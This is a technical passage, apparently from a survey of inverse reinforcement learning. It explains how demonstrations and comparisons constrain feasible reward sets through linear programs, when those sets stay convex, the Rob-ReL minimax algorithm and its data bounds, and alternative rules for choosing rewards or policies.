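$$v(s) \ge r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} p(s'|s,a)\, v(s') \quad \text{for every } s \text{ and } a,$$

$$(1-\gamma)\sum_s \mu(s)\, v(s) - \langle d^{\pi_k}, r\rangle \le t_k \quad \text{for every demonstrator } k.$$

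(The factor $1-\gamma$ appears because these returns are averages over time.) To see why this works, take any policy $\pi$, multiply each inequality in the first line by $d^\pi(s,a)$ and add them up. The values of later states cancel, leaving

$$(1-\gamma)\sum_s \mu(s)\, v(s) \ge \langle d^{\pi}, r\rangle .$$

So the left-hand side is an upper bound on the return of every policy. If this bound is within $t_k$ of a demonstrator's return, then the best return is too. Conversely, suppose every demonstrator's return is within its tolerance of the best return. Setting $v$ to the optimal value of each state satisfies the first line and makes the bound equal to the best return, so the second line also holds. This $v$ depends on the reward and the environment but not on the demonstrator, so all demonstrators in the same environment can share it.

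Everything here is linear in $r$ and $v$ together. The grid has 2,000 unknown rewards and 400 unknown values, with 2,000 inequalities in the first line and one per demonstrator in the second. Standard software can handle a linear program of that size.

The published result covers only near-optimal demonstrations, but the near-worst version follows by replacing the ceiling with a floor $u$:

$$u(s) \le r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} p(s'|s,a)\, u(s') \quad \text{for every } s \text{ and } a,$$

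$$\langle d^{\pi_k}, r\rangle - (1-\gamma)\sum_s \mu(s)\, u(s) \le t_k \quad \text{for every near-worst demonstrator } k.$$

Multiplying by $d^\pi(s,a)$ and summing over $s$ and $a$ shows that $(1-\gamma)\sum_s \mu(s)u(s)$ is at most the return of any policy. This lower bound reaches the worst return when $u(s)$ is the lowest value that any policy can achieve from $s$. With a finite horizon, both programs need a separate vector for each time step, and the factors of $\gamma$ and $1-\gamma$ disappear.

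In the robot example, $v$ and $u$ are single numbers. All three rewards must lie between $u$ and $v$. The demonstration of A requires $v \le r_A + 0.1$, and the demonstration of C requires $u \ge r_C - 0.1$.

The linear program also makes it easy to add assumptions. Kim and colleagues suggest requiring the first inequality to hold by a margin of at least $\delta$ for every state-action pair that no demonstrator visits. They prove that any policy then falls short of the best by at least $\delta$ times the share of its time spent on such pairs, minus the smallest tolerance. If only A has been demonstrated, with a tolerance of 0.1, and $\delta = 0.3$, then A must beat both B and C by at least 0.2. The requirement rules out constant rewards and keeps the set convex, but it assumes that unseen behaviour is worse. If B were really as good as A, it would remove the true reward.

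### When the inequality points the other way

Suppose there are two actions and a policy that chooses each half the time. Someone says that this policy is at least $L$ below the best, where $L$ is positive and at most 0.5. Here is how it performs under two reward functions and their midpoint:

| Rewards | Best return | Policy's return | Worst return |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| (0, 1) | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
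| (0.5, 0.5) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The policy's return is 0.5 below the best under each of the first two reward functions, so both satisfy the statement. The policy is optimal under their midpoint, which therefore doesn't satisfy it, so the set is not convex, however small $L$ is. The same reward functions show that "at least $L$ above the worst" doesn't keep the set convex either. Nor does "at most a fraction $\alpha$ of the best" for $0.5 \le \alpha < 1$, since the policy earns 50% of the best return under the first two reward functions and 100% under their midpoint.

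The linear program can't express such a statement either. Its ceiling can be higher than the best return, so a large enough $v$ always satisfies a requirement that the ceiling be at least $L$ above the policy's return, and the requirement has no effect.

The midpoint between any reward function $r$ and its mirror image $1-r$ is a constant reward of 0.5. So a statement that is true of some reward function and its mirror image, but not of constant rewards, can't define a convex set. "The choice of policy changes the return by at least $L$" is an example, because mirroring doesn't change the gap between the highest and lowest returns. To keep the set convex, a statement that the task matters has to specify which policy is better than which.

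Naming the better policy usually keeps the set convex. "C is at least 0.5 below the best" allows either A or B to be the route that beats C, but "C is at least 0.5 below A" is a comparison with a margin and therefore linear. If the learner knows that the demonstrated policy $\pi^E$ is optimal, it can replace $J^*(r)$ with $J^{\pi^E}(r)$, which also makes "at least $L$ below the best" linear.

If $\pi^E$ is only within $t$ of the best, the replacement is no longer exact, but a weaker linear statement still follows:

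$$J^{\pi^E}(r) - J^{\pi}(r) \ge L - t .$$

For example, if A is within 0.1 of the best and C is at least 0.9 below the best, then A beats C by at least 0.8. Replacing the original statement with this comparison keeps the true reward in the set and makes the set convex, but also admits some rewards that the original would exclude.

A learner with no such demonstration can split the set into convex pieces, one for each deterministic policy that might be the better one, and search each piece separately. This is easy with three routes but infeasible with $5^{400}$ policies.

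### Choice probabilities and random experts

Two other kinds of feedback in Lazzati and Metelli's list put linear constraints on the reward, though they look nonlinear. One is a known Bradley–Terry preference probability $q$, which is equivalent to an exact margin of $\log\frac{q}{1-q}$.

The other is an expert who follows the maximum-entropy model exactly. Such an expert maximises the return plus a bonus for randomness, whose size is set by a temperature $\tau$. At every state the expert can reach, the reward function must have the form

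$$r_h(s,a) = \tau \log \pi_h(a|s) + V_h(s) - \sum_{s'} p_h(s'|s,a)\, V_{h+1}(s') ,$$

where the $V_h(s)$ can be any numbers, with $V_{H+1} = 0$. Since $\pi$ and $\tau$ are known, the right-hand side is linear in $V$, and the possible rewards form a flat set. If someone with $\tau = 1$ takes A 48% of the time, B 32% and C 20%, then A's lead over B must be $\log(0.48/0.32)$, or about 0.41, but all three rewards can still move up and down together.

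An unknown temperature causes no difficulty in either case. It multiplies known logarithms, so the conditions are linear in the reward and the temperature together. An unknown fraction is different because it multiplies a return, which is itself unknown. Suppose B earns at least a fraction $\alpha$ of A's return, and the learner tries to find $\alpha$ along with the rewards:

| | $r_A$ | $r_B$ | $\alpha$ | $\alpha\, r_A$ | Is $r_B \ge \alpha\, r_A$? |
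|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First candidate | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1 | 0.2 | Yes |
| Second candidate | 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | Yes |
| Midpoint | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.36 | No |

For one "at least" comparison, the learner can avoid the problem by using the smallest fraction the judge considers possible. That doesn't work when several exact comparisons share the same unknown fraction $\alpha$. For example, if B's return is the same fraction of A's as C's is of B's, then the returns (1, 1, 1) and (1, 0.5, 0.25) for A, B and C both fit, but their average, (1, 0.75, 0.625), does not. Since the set is convex for any fixed $\alpha$, the learner could try a hundred values of $\alpha$ and solve a convex problem for each. The learner doesn't need to search over unknown margins and tolerances this way, because they are added to returns instead of multiplying them.

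The following table collects these results. "No" means that the set is not convex in general, though it can be in special cases.

| Statement | Condition | Convex? |
|---|---|---|
| Within $t$ of the best | $J^*(r) - J^\pi(r) \le t$ | Yes |
| Within $t$ of the worst | $J^\pi(r) - J_{\min}(r) \le t$ | Yes |
| At least, at most or exactly a known fraction of a named policy's return | $J^{\pi^1}(r) \ge,\ \le \text{ or } = \alpha J^{\pi^2}(r)$ | Yes |
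| At least a known fraction of the best | $J^\pi(r) \ge \alpha J^*(r)$ | Yes |
| Known Bradley–Terry preference probability | $J^{\pi^1}(r) - J^{\pi^2}(r) = \log\frac{q}{1-q}$ | Yes |
| Exactly maximum-entropy expert | The formula for $r_h(s,a)$ above | Yes |
| At least $L$ below the best | $J^*(r) - J^\pi(r) \ge L$ | No |
| At least $L$ above the worst | $J^\pi(r) - J_{\min}(r) \ge L$ | No |
| At most a known fraction of the best | $J^\pi(r) \le \alpha J^*(r)$ | No |
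| An unknown fraction, learned with the reward | $J^{\pi^1}(r) \ge \alpha J^{\pi^2}(r)$, with $\alpha$ also unknown | No |

The statement that a policy earns at least a fraction $\alpha$ of the best possible return keeps the set of rewards convex, because it requires $\alpha J^*(r) - J^\pi(r) \le 0$ and the left side is convex in $r$. It may also be the easiest of these statements for a person to make, since it requires neither a unit of reward nor a specific policy to compare against, though it needs a meaningful zero.

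### Testing one reward at a time

In *Reward Compatibility*, Lazzati and colleagues allow the suboptimality gap to lie between a lower limit $L$ and an upper limit $U$. The upper limit defines a convex set of rewards, but a positive $L$ removes a convex region from it. In the example with two routes and a fair coin, a gap between 0.1 and 0.3 means that the two rewards differ by 0.2 to 0.6 in either direction, so the allowed rewards form two separate strips.

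Their approach does not depend on convexity because it checks proposed reward functions and never searches over them. For each one, the algorithm computes the best return, subtracts the expert's return and checks whether the gap is in the range. For example, it would accept (1, 0.6), where the coin toss has a gap of 0.2, and reject (0.8, 0.8), where the gap is 0. The amount of data it needs grows at the same rate for optimal and suboptimal experts.

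This works well for checking a reward function that somebody already has in mind, but it is a poor way to find the extremes of the feasible set. Testing every combination of three rewards in steps of 0.1 takes 1,331 trials. With 10 states, two actions and five time steps, there are 100 rewards, and the number of trials has 105 digits. Lazzati and Metelli used a grid of this kind to check their algorithm's answer in an experiment where the reward function had only three unknown numbers.

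### Convex methods in practice

Ng and Russell's original method was already convex. Requiring a deterministic expert to be optimal in every state gives linear constraints. Each margin that the method maximises is a minimum of linear functions, so it is concave, and maximising a concave function under linear constraints is a convex problem. Zhu and colleagues rewrite this problem so that a few lines of code can pass it to a standard solver. On a 16 by 16 grid with the expert's full policy known, the solver took 1.65 seconds. The cosine similarity between the recovered and true rewards was 0.85, where 1 means identical up to scale. The best actions under the two reward functions agreed in 94% of states. Since the constraints make the expert's action optimal everywhere, the other 6% are presumably ties or rounding errors.

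The method's constraints have no tolerance, so if an expert pursues conflicting goals in turn, the all-zero reward may be the only solution. Zhu and colleagues handle this by splitting the recording wherever the goal changes and fitting a separate reward function to each part. Each fit is still a convex problem, but the split requires knowing or estimating when the goal changed.

They also write that most formulations of inverse reinforcement learning are non-convex. The maximum-entropy likelihood is an exception if the reward function assigns a separate number to each state and action and the learner knows the environment, the temperature and the expert's occupancy measure. The expected log-likelihood, multiplied by $\tau$, is then the expert's return minus the highest value any policy can achieve, including the randomness bonus. That highest value is convex in the reward, so the whole expression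 is concave and every local maximum is a global one. The global maximum can still be wrong. In the example where a few bad demonstrators outvoted a good one, the likelihood was also concave, but its global maximum ranked the routes in the wrong order.

When the environment is unknown, the way a method handles uncertainty can destroy convexity. In *A Unified Linear Programming Framework for Offline Reward Learning from Human Demonstrations and Feedback*, Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2024) estimate the feasible set from a fixed collection of recordings. They note that a concurrent method by Zhao and colleagues penalises rarely visited state-action pairs in a way that makes the set non-convex. Their own method uses only linear constraints, which keeps the set convex. Estimated visit frequencies and transitions rarely agree exactly, so strict constraints could rule out the expert's own behaviour.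 The framework therefore tolerates some mismatch between the two, and also allows the expert to be somewhat suboptimal. Comparisons between pairs of trajectories enter as extra linear constraints, with no model of how people choose. As a side effect, any state-action pair missing from the recordings gets a reward of zero, the middle of the range from −1 to 1, whether or not the expert had a reason to avoid it.

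Convexity doesn't depend on having a finite number of states, either. In *Randomized algorithms and PAC bounds for inverse reinforcement learning in continuous spaces*, Kamoutsi, Schmitt-Förster and colleagues (2024) derive a similar linear problem for continuous states and actions, with infinitely many unknowns and constraints. To make it solvable, they restrict the unknown functions to weighted sums of known features and check only a random sample of the constraints. *Data-Driven Inverse Reinforcement Learning of Linear Systems with Model Uncertainty* (2026) also derives a convex formulation, for linear control systems.

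### Neural-network rewards

A reward function that is a weighted sum of known features keeps all of these properties, because returns are then linear in the weights, but a neural network does not. Suppose a tiny network computes the reward of route A as the product of two weights, $r_A = w_1 w_2$, and this reward must be at least 0.5. The weights (1, 1) and (−1, −1) both give A a reward of 1, but their midpoint, (0, 0), gives it 0. The set of possible weights is therefore not convex, even though the set of possible rewards still is. This matters because training adjusts the weights.

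For large problems, Kim and colleagues use one network for the reward and another for the ceiling $v$, and replace the constraints with penalties for violating them. The penalties are convex in the rewards and values but not in the networks' weights, so training can end in a local optimum. The trained reward function may also violate some constraints, and the penalties are computed only on recorded state-action pairs. Kim and colleagues do not analyze whether training converges. In their experiment with arithmetic tools, they trained the language model with a variant of this penalty method, so the linear program's guarantees do not apply to the results.

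## How is an answer computed, and how much data does it take?

A feasible set usually contains many reward functions, but someone who asks how much better policy 1 is than policy 2 wants one number. Most methods take whichever feasible reward their optimiser reaches and treat it as the true one. Lazzati and Metelli instead propose the minimax choice, the number with the smallest worst-case error over the feasible set.

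### The midpoint of the range

Write $\Delta(r) = \langle d^{\pi^1} - d^{\pi^2}, r\rangle$ for the difference in return, and let $m$ and $M$ be its smallest and largest values over the feasible set. If the learner answers $x$, the error is greatest at one of the two ends:

$$\max_{r \in \mathcal{R}_{\mathcal{F}}} |x - \Delta(r)| = \max\{x - m,\; M - x\} .$$

Raising $x$ increases the first term and lowers the second, so the larger of the two is smallest when they are equal. They are equal at the midpoint, $x = (m+M)/2$, where the worst error is $(M-m)/2$.

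For the question of how much better route A is than route B, two of the earlier sets of statements give:

| What the learner knows | Range of $r_A - r_B$ | Best answer | Worst error |
|---|---|---|---|
| A is within 0.1 of the best | −0.1 to 1 | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| B earns between 50% and 80% of A, and A beats C by at least 0.3 | 0.06 to 0.5 | 0.28 | 0.22 |

The true difference is 0.4, so the first answer is off by 0.05 and the second by 0.12. The extra feedback improves the guarantee, but the better-informed learner does slightly worse here by bad luck.

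A learner who picks an arbitrary feasible reward could choose one end of the range when the truth is at the other. The worst error is then $M - m$, which is 1.1 in the first row and 0.44 in the second, twice the worst error from choosing the midpoint.

The formula also works for sets that aren't convex, though its result can lie outside the set. In the earlier coin-toss example, where the rewards of A and B must differ by at least 0.2, the minimax answer is the midpoint, 0, even though a difference of 0 is ruled out.

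Once the learner has $m$ and $M$, it can calculate how wrong an answer from any other source could be. Someone who said 0.8 in the second case could be wrong by as much as 0.74. The learner can also use $m$ and $M$ to decide what to ask next. Lazzati and Metelli suggest considering the least helpful reply that each type of feedback could produce, and requesting the type for which that reply reduces the worst error most. If the learner already knows that A is within 0.1 of the best, asking for a nearly worst route scores zero by this test, because the reply might be C, which leaves the range for A and B unchanged.

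### Rob-ReL, step by step

If the learner knows the environments and the policies exactly, it can solve the linear program with a ceiling and a floor twice, once for $m$ and once for $M$. But the learner usually has only recordings. Lazzati and Metelli's algorithm, Rob-ReL (Robustness for Reward Learning), handles that case for near-optimal demonstrations and ordinary comparisons between policies or single runs.

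Rob-ReL estimates the occupancies of each policy in the question or the feedback by counting over a set of recorded runs. If the agent was in state $s$ and took action $a$ at step $h$ in 30 runs out of 100, then $\hat d_h(s,a) = 0.3$. A comparison of two single runs needs no estimation, because each run is fully visible.

**Exploring without a reward.** To use a near-optimal demonstration, the learner needs to know the best achievable return in the demonstrator's environment. The demonstrator's own runs don't reveal this, so the learner has to explore that environment and build a model of its transitions. It can't concentrate on high-reward places, as an ordinary reinforcement learner does, because the reward is unknown and will change at every iteration. Rob-ReL therefore uses RF-Express, an existing algorithm that explores well enough to allow planning for any reward function afterwards.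 Comparisons need no exploration. The environment in which the question is asked needs none either, because the occupancy measures contain all the relevant information about it.

**Putting a price on violations.** To find $m$, Rob-ReL gives every statement a non-negative price $\lambda$ and adds the priced violations to the difference it is minimising. The result is called the Lagrangian:

$$L(r,\lambda) = \langle \hat d^{\pi^1} - \hat d^{\pi^2}, r\rangle + \sum_i \lambda_i\big(\hat J^*_i(r) - \langle \hat d_i, r\rangle - t_i\big) + \sum_j \lambda_j \langle \hat d_j^{\text{worse}} - \hat d_j^{\text{better}}, r\rangle .$$

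The first sum runs over the demonstrations and the second over the comparisons. Each bracket is positive when $r$ violates the statement.

**Alternating updates.** Starting from zero rewards and zero prices, Rob-ReL repeats two small steps of size $\eta$:

$$r \leftarrow \text{clip}\big(r - \eta\, \partial_r L\big), \qquad \lambda \leftarrow \text{clip}\big(\lambda + \eta\, \partial_\lambda L\big) .$$

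The first clip keeps rewards between 0 and 1, and the second keeps prices non-negative and below a set limit. The price of a statement rises while the current reward violates it and falls while there is room to spare. The direction for the rewards is

$$\partial_r L = \hat d^{\pi^1} - \hat d^{\pi^2} + \sum_i \lambda_i\big(\hat d^{\,\text{best}}_i - \hat d_i\big) + \sum_j \lambda_j\big(\hat d_j^{\text{worse}} - \hat d_j^{\text{better}}\big) .$$

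Here $\hat d^{\,\text{best}}_i$ is the occupancy measure of the best policy under the current reward, in the estimated model of environment $i$. Rob-ReL finds this policy by backward induction, working from the last time step to the first and choosing the best action in each state. (Strictly, $\partial_r L$ is a subgradient, because the best return has corners where one policy overtakes another.)

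Suppose the robot's only feedback is that A is within 0.1 of the best, and the step size is 0.1. While the Lagrange multiplier on this constraint is zero, each update raises B's reward by 0.1 and leaves A's at 0. Once B is more than 0.1 ahead, the multiplier rises. When it passes 1, the updates reverse and favour A. The rewards and the multiplier then circle around the solution, where B leads by 0.1 and the multiplier is 1, so Rob-ReL uses the average of all the rewards it has tried, not the last one.

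**Combining the ends.** The same procedure with the signs reversed gives $M$. Rob-ReL then reports the midpoint and half the distance.

### How much data and how many steps

Lazzati and Metelli prove that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the answer's error is at most the true worst-case error plus $\varepsilon$. The reported worst-case error is also within $\varepsilon$ of the correct one. For $S$ states, $A$ actions and horizon $H$, and ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, this takes at most

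$$\frac{SAH^5}{\varepsilon^2\xi^2}\log\frac1\delta \;\text{ recorded runs per policy}, \qquad \frac{SAH^5}{\varepsilon^2\xi^2}\Big(S+\log\frac1\delta\Big) \;\text{ exploratory runs per demonstration environment}.$$

With $F$ pieces of feedback in total, the number of iterations is at most of the order of

$$\frac{H^{5/2}}{\xi\varepsilon^2}\Big(\sqrt{SA}+\frac{\sqrt H}{\xi}\Big)\bigg(1+\sqrt{HF\Big(\frac{H}{\xi^2}+SA\Big)}\bigg)^2 .$$

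The number $\xi$ comes from Slater's condition, which assumes that some reward function satisfies every statement by a margin of at least $\xi$. If the feasible set is too thin to contain such a reward, a tiny error in the estimates can move the set a long way or leave it empty.

The answer's sensitivity to a statement is how far the answer moves, per unit of change, when the statement's tolerance changes slightly. In the robot example, raising the tolerance by 0.01 lowers $m$ by 0.01, so the sensitivity is 1. In general, the proof only bounds the sum of the sensitivities by $4H/\xi$, so estimation errors could grow by about that factor. To get the answer within $\varepsilon$, the proof therefore requires the returns in the constraints to be accurate to about $\xi\varepsilon/(10H)$. With $H = 5$ and $\xi = \varepsilon = 0.1$, that is 0.0002, on a scale where returns run from 0 to 5.

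Part of this data requirement is unavoidable. Lazzati and colleagues proved that estimating an expert's suboptimality gap to within $\varepsilon$ under every reward function takes, in the worst case, on the order of $H^3SA(S+\log\frac1\delta)/\varepsilon^2$ exploratory runs, and that RF-Express achieves this up to logarithmic factors. For a single reward fixed in advance, the $S$ inside the parentheses disappears. Rob-ReL's bound is larger by a factor of $H^2/\xi^2$, which comes from the Lagrange multipliers.

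The assumption implies that $\xi$ can't exceed the smallest tolerance, though Lazzati and Metelli don't mention this. No policy can be better than optimal, so a near-optimal demonstration can satisfy its constraint by a margin of at most $t$. A perfect demonstration, with $t = 0$, leaves no margin, so the theorem doesn't cover it, although Rob-ReL accepts it as input. Halving a tolerance makes a true statement more informative, but it can also quadruple the data that the theorem requires.

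The iteration bound is far too pessimistic to use as a guide. For the robot with one demonstration, a tolerance of 0.1 and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the constants in the proof give a step size of about one millionth and roughly half a trillion iterations, although the problem has only three unknowns and can be solved in one line of algebra. The theorem does establish that the amount of computation grows polynomially in every quantity, whereas the number of deterministic policies grows exponentially with the number of states.

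### Adding near-worst demonstrations and fractions

Lazzati and Metelli don't give a full proof that Rob-ReL's guarantees extend to near-worst demonstrations and fractional comparisons, but the changes to the algorithm are small:

| Feedback | What the price multiplies in the reward update | Planning at each iteration | Exploration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within $t$ of the best | $\hat d^{\,\text{best}} - \hat d^{\pi}$ | For the highest return | Yes |
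| Within $t$ of the worst | $\hat d^{\pi} - \hat d^{\,\text{worst}}$ | For the lowest return | Yes |
| $\pi^1$ earns at least $\alpha$ of $\pi^2$'s return | $\alpha\,\hat d^{\pi^2} - \hat d^{\pi^1}$ | None | None |
| $\pi^1$ earns at most $\alpha$ of $\pi^2$'s return | $\hat d^{\pi^1} - \alpha\,\hat d^{\pi^2}$ | None | None |

For a near-worst demonstration, backward induction chooses the worst action in each state instead of the best. Most of the missing proof follows from the mirror property, which converts the problem of finding the lowest return under $r$ into that of finding the highest return under $1-r$. RF-Express estimates the highest return accurately for every reward function at once, so it can estimate the lowest return from the same data with the same accuracy. The update is still a difference between two occupancy measures, and the rest of the proof holds with the same constants.

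A fractional comparison is simpler because it only reweights one occupancy measure. For example, "B earns at least half of what A earns" contributes $(0.5, -1, 0)$ to the robot's update. When the fraction $\alpha$ is at most 1, these vectors stay within the length the proof allows, and estimation errors have no more effect than in an ordinary comparison.

The extensions also need a reward function that satisfies every feedback constraint by a positive margin. One always exists if the feedback consists only of near-optimal demonstrations, near-worst demonstrations and "at least $\alpha$" comparisons, provided that every tolerance is positive and every $\alpha$ is below 1. If every action has a reward of 1, every policy returns $H$, so the margin is the full tolerance for each demonstration and $(1-\alpha)H$ for each comparison. The theorem then applies with $\xi$ equal to the smallest of these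 margins. An "at most" comparison with $\alpha$ below 1 rules out this constant reward, so the learner needs a different one, and several such comparisons together may allow only a very small margin.

An "exactly" statement never satisfies the condition, because it combines an "at least" statement with an "at most" statement, and any reward that satisfies one with a margin violates the other. This isn't a problem when the learner knows the occupancy measures exactly, since a linear program can handle equations directly. When the learner has only estimates, the errors slightly change each equation, and the all-zero reward may be the only one that satisfies several of them at once.

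The learner can avoid this by widening the statement from "B earns exactly 60% of what A earns" to "B earns between 55% and 65% of what A earns". The rewards (1, 0.6, 0.1) satisfy the wider statement with a margin of 0.05. The range of $r_A - r_B$ grows from 0–0.4 to 0–0.45, and the worst error rises only from 0.2 to 0.225. But halving the width of the interval halves the margin, which quadruples the data bound.

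### A simulated road

Lazzati and Metelli illustrate Rob-ReL with a simulated three-lane road. Each stretch of a lane contains a ball, a square, a triangle or nothing, which makes 12 states, and a run lasts five steps. The driver can try to move left, stay in lane or move right, but doesn't always succeed. Alice values the ball at 0.7, the square at 0.1, the triangle at 0.2 and an empty stretch at 0. The learner has to estimate how much more Alice likes a policy that always steers right than one that always steers left. The true difference is 0.39.

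The learner received six pieces of feedback consistent with Alice's values: one near-optimal demonstration with a tolerance of 1, two policy comparisons and three comparisons of single runs. After 1,200 iterations with a step size of 0.01, which took a few seconds on a laptop, Rob-ReL placed the difference in the range −0.62 to 1.02. Its answer was the midpoint, 0.2, which could be wrong by at most 0.82. An arbitrary feasible reward could have been wrong by up to 1.64.

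The answer was off by 0.19, much less than the guarantee allowed. But the range includes zero, so the six true statements about three unknown numbers were not enough to determine which policy Alice prefers. A method that returned only one feasible reward would not have shown this uncertainty.

This experiment tested only the optimisation. The learner had the exact policies and transition probabilities, so the sample bounds didn't apply. The feedback included neither a near-worst demonstration nor a fractional comparison, so the simulation didn't test either extension.

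### Other ways to pick a reward

Kim and colleagues choose a reward by comparing the demonstrators with a baseline policy that is known, or assumed, to be much worse. If $\bar d$ is the demonstrators' average occupancy measure, they pick the feasible reward that maximises

$$\langle \bar d - d^{\text{base}},\, r\rangle .$$

This is a single linear program. If there is no natural baseline, Kim and colleagues suggest a policy that acts at random.

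They use this rule to rank behaviour, which it suits, but it is a poor way to estimate how much better one policy is than another. Suppose A is the only demonstrator and B is the baseline. The rule then selects the feasible reward with the largest difference between A and B, so its estimate is the upper end of the range.

Another possibility is to average all the feasible rewards. The table compares the rules for the robot when the learner knows only that A is within 0.1 of the best:

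| Rule | Estimate of $r_A - r_B$ | Worst error | Actual error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Midpoint | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.05 |
| Average over the feasible part of the cube | 0.32 | 0.68 | 0.08 |
| Largest gap over a random baseline | 1 | 1.1 | 0.6 |
| Arbitrary feasible reward | −0.1 to 1 | 0.55 to 1.1 | 0 to 0.6 |

The average would be the natural choice if every reward in the cube were equally likely beforehand. The midpoint requires no such assumption, but it doesn't reflect how much of the feasible set lies near each end.

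When the learner must return a whole reward function, the minimax choice can lie outside the feasible set. Lazzati and Metelli cite an example that, converted to rewards from 0 to 1, is equivalent to knowing only that the three routes' rewards add up to at least 2. Each reward could still be anything from 0 to 1, so the learner minimizes the largest possible error in any one reward by answering (0.5, 0.5, 0.5). Those rewards add up to only 1.5, so the answer is outside the feasible set.

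### When the answer is a policy

Often only a good policy is needed, not the reward itself. Planning with an arbitrary feasible reward can then produce a very bad policy. For example, suppose A is known to be optimal and the learner picks a constant reward. Every policy is optimal under that reward, so the planner may send the robot along C, even though choosing A directly would have carried no risk.

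The minimax version of planning chooses the policy whose largest possible suboptimality gap is smallest. If the learner knows that A is within 0.1 of the best action, always taking A has a gap of at most 0.1, but a random policy is sometimes better. Suppose the only candidate rewards are (1, 0, 0) and (0.9, 1, 0). Always taking A has a gap of 0.1 under the second candidate, while taking A with probability 10/11 and B otherwise has a gap of about 0.09 under either. Lazzati and Metelli discuss this example and recommend choosing between the two actions with equal probability, which is a mistake because that policy has a gap of 0.5 under the first candidate.

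This policy is hard to compute in larger problems because the suboptimality gap is convex in the reward, and maximising a convex function can mean checking a huge number of corners. In *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, Lazzati and Metelli (2025) object to the worst-case rule for this reason and because it may be too conservative.

#### Planning with the average reward

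Their alternative minimises the average suboptimality gap over the feasible set. Because returns are linear in the reward, this is the same as planning with the set's average reward, or centroid.

The average depends on how one weights the rewards, and equal weights can favor some policies before there are any demonstrations. Suppose going left leads to one prize, going right leads to a choice of two, and all three values are random. Going right is then best two times in three. Lazzati and Metelli remove this bias by limiting the values of states and the advantages of actions instead of the rewards. Every deterministic policy then has the same initial weight, although this may not hold in a new environment.

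With these weights, the centroid for an optimal deterministic expert, after shifting and rescaling, is 1 for the action the expert takes in each visited state and 0 for the other actions there. In states the expert never visits, every action gets $1/A$. If the expert instead follows the maximum-entropy model and visits every state, the centroid is $\log \pi^E(a|s)$.

Estimating it takes little data. If the expert visits $n$ states, each in at least a fraction $p$ of runs, then $\log(n/\delta)/p$ runs are enough to recover the first formula exactly with probability $1-\delta$, as long as each run has at least as many steps as there are states. For ten visited states, $p = 0.1$ and 95% confidence, that is 53 runs, and no exploration is needed.

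The centroid policy stays close to imitation. In one simulation, it still mostly repeated the expert's actions in the states the expert had visited, even though the arrow actions moved the agent in the opposite direction in the new environment. The rescaling also discards the size of the rewards, so the centroid doesn't show how much better one policy is than another. The closed forms cover only optimal experts and two models of random experts. With near-worst or fractional feedback, the learner could still plan with an average reward, but would have to approximate it, for instance by drawing random samples from the feasible set.

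#### Guarding against the lowest return

Huang, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Learning safe policies with expert guidance*, use a different worst case. They choose the policy whose lowest return over all consistent rewards is highest:

$$\max_\pi \min_{r \in \mathcal{R}_{\mathcal{F}}} J^\pi(r) .$$

For a fixed policy, the return is linear in the reward, so this problem is tractable where the suboptimality version isn't.

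The two rules can produce different policies. In an example from the paper, the expert takes a top route that earns 100 under one reward function and 70 under another, while a bottom route earns 90 under both. Huang and colleagues' rule always takes the bottom route, which guarantees 90. The rule that minimises the worst suboptimality gap takes the top route a third of the time, which limits the loss to 6.7 under either reward function.

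Their rule also depends on the lowest reward allowed. On the robot's scale from 0 to 1, demonstrations and fractional comparisons never exclude the all-zero reward, so every policy's lowest possible return is zero and the rule can't choose between policies. Huang and colleagues allow negative rewards, which lets their rule treat an unfamiliar feature of the environment as potentially harmful.

They give an exact algorithm that runs in polynomial time but is slow in practice, and a faster one that works like a repeated game. In each round, one player picks the best policy against the rewards chosen so far, and the other picks the consistent reward that is worst for the policies chosen so far. Both add some random noise to the totals first. The final policy picks one of the round policies at random. With $k$ features and $T$ rounds, its guaranteed return is within

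$$\frac{k^2\big(6+4\sqrt{\ln(1/\zeta)}\big)}{\sqrt T}$$

of the best possible guarantee, with probability at least $1-2\zeta$. For five features and 90% confidence, bringing this down to 0.1 takes about ten million rounds.

Both algorithms access the feasible set only through a routine that checks a proposed reward and, if the reward fails, returns a linear inequality that the reward violates. For a near-optimal expert, the routine finds the best policy under the proposed reward and compares its return with the expert's. Huang and colleagues note that a similar routine works for an expert whose return is at least a known fraction of the best return. Near-worst demonstrations would need a routine that finds the worst policy. A fractional comparison between named policies is already a linear inequality.

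In the first experiment, an expert crossed a 10 by 10 grid containing four types of terrain. The learner then had to cross a 50 by 50 grid that also contained a fifth type. It used the four familiar types in roughly the same proportions as the expert and avoided the fifth entirely. In the second experiment, a cart balancing a pole could pass a blue block on one side or a yellow block on the other. A learner that had seen only an expert avoiding the blue block kept away from both. After it also received the policy of an expert who had moved towards the yellow block, it ranged further in that direction.

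## What can this feedback identify, and what stays hidden?

Demonstrations and comparisons constrain a reward function only through the returns it gives to policies. If two reward functions give every policy the same return in an environment, they satisfy the same constraints, so no amount of this feedback from that environment can distinguish them.

Such pairs are easy to construct. Suppose a robot first chooses the left or the right room, and then either cleans the room or waits in it. Here are two possible sets of rewards:

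| Action | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the left room | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Clean the left room | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Wait in the left room | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Choose the right room | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Clean the right room | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Wait in the right room | 0 | 0 |

Version 2 subtracts 0.4 from the reward for choosing the left room and adds it to the reward for whatever the robot does there, so the totals don't change. Cleaning earns 0.8 on the left and 0.7 on the right, and waiting earns 0.6 on the left and 0.4 on the right. People with either version in mind would make the same statements about these policies.

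### Potential shaping

Moving reward between steps in this way is called potential shaping. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, credit the idea to a 1999 paper by Ng and colleagues, who proved that it never changes which policies are optimal. Pick any number $\Phi_h(s)$, the potential, for each state and step, with $\Phi_{H+1} = 0$. The shaped reward is

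$$r'_h(s,a) = r_h(s,a) + \sum_{s'} p_h(s'|s,a)\,\Phi_{h+1}(s') - \Phi_h(s) .$$

In the expected total, every later potential appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so only the potential of the starting state $s_0$ is left:

$$J^\pi(r') = J^\pi(r) - \Phi_1(s_0) \quad \text{for every policy } \pi .$$

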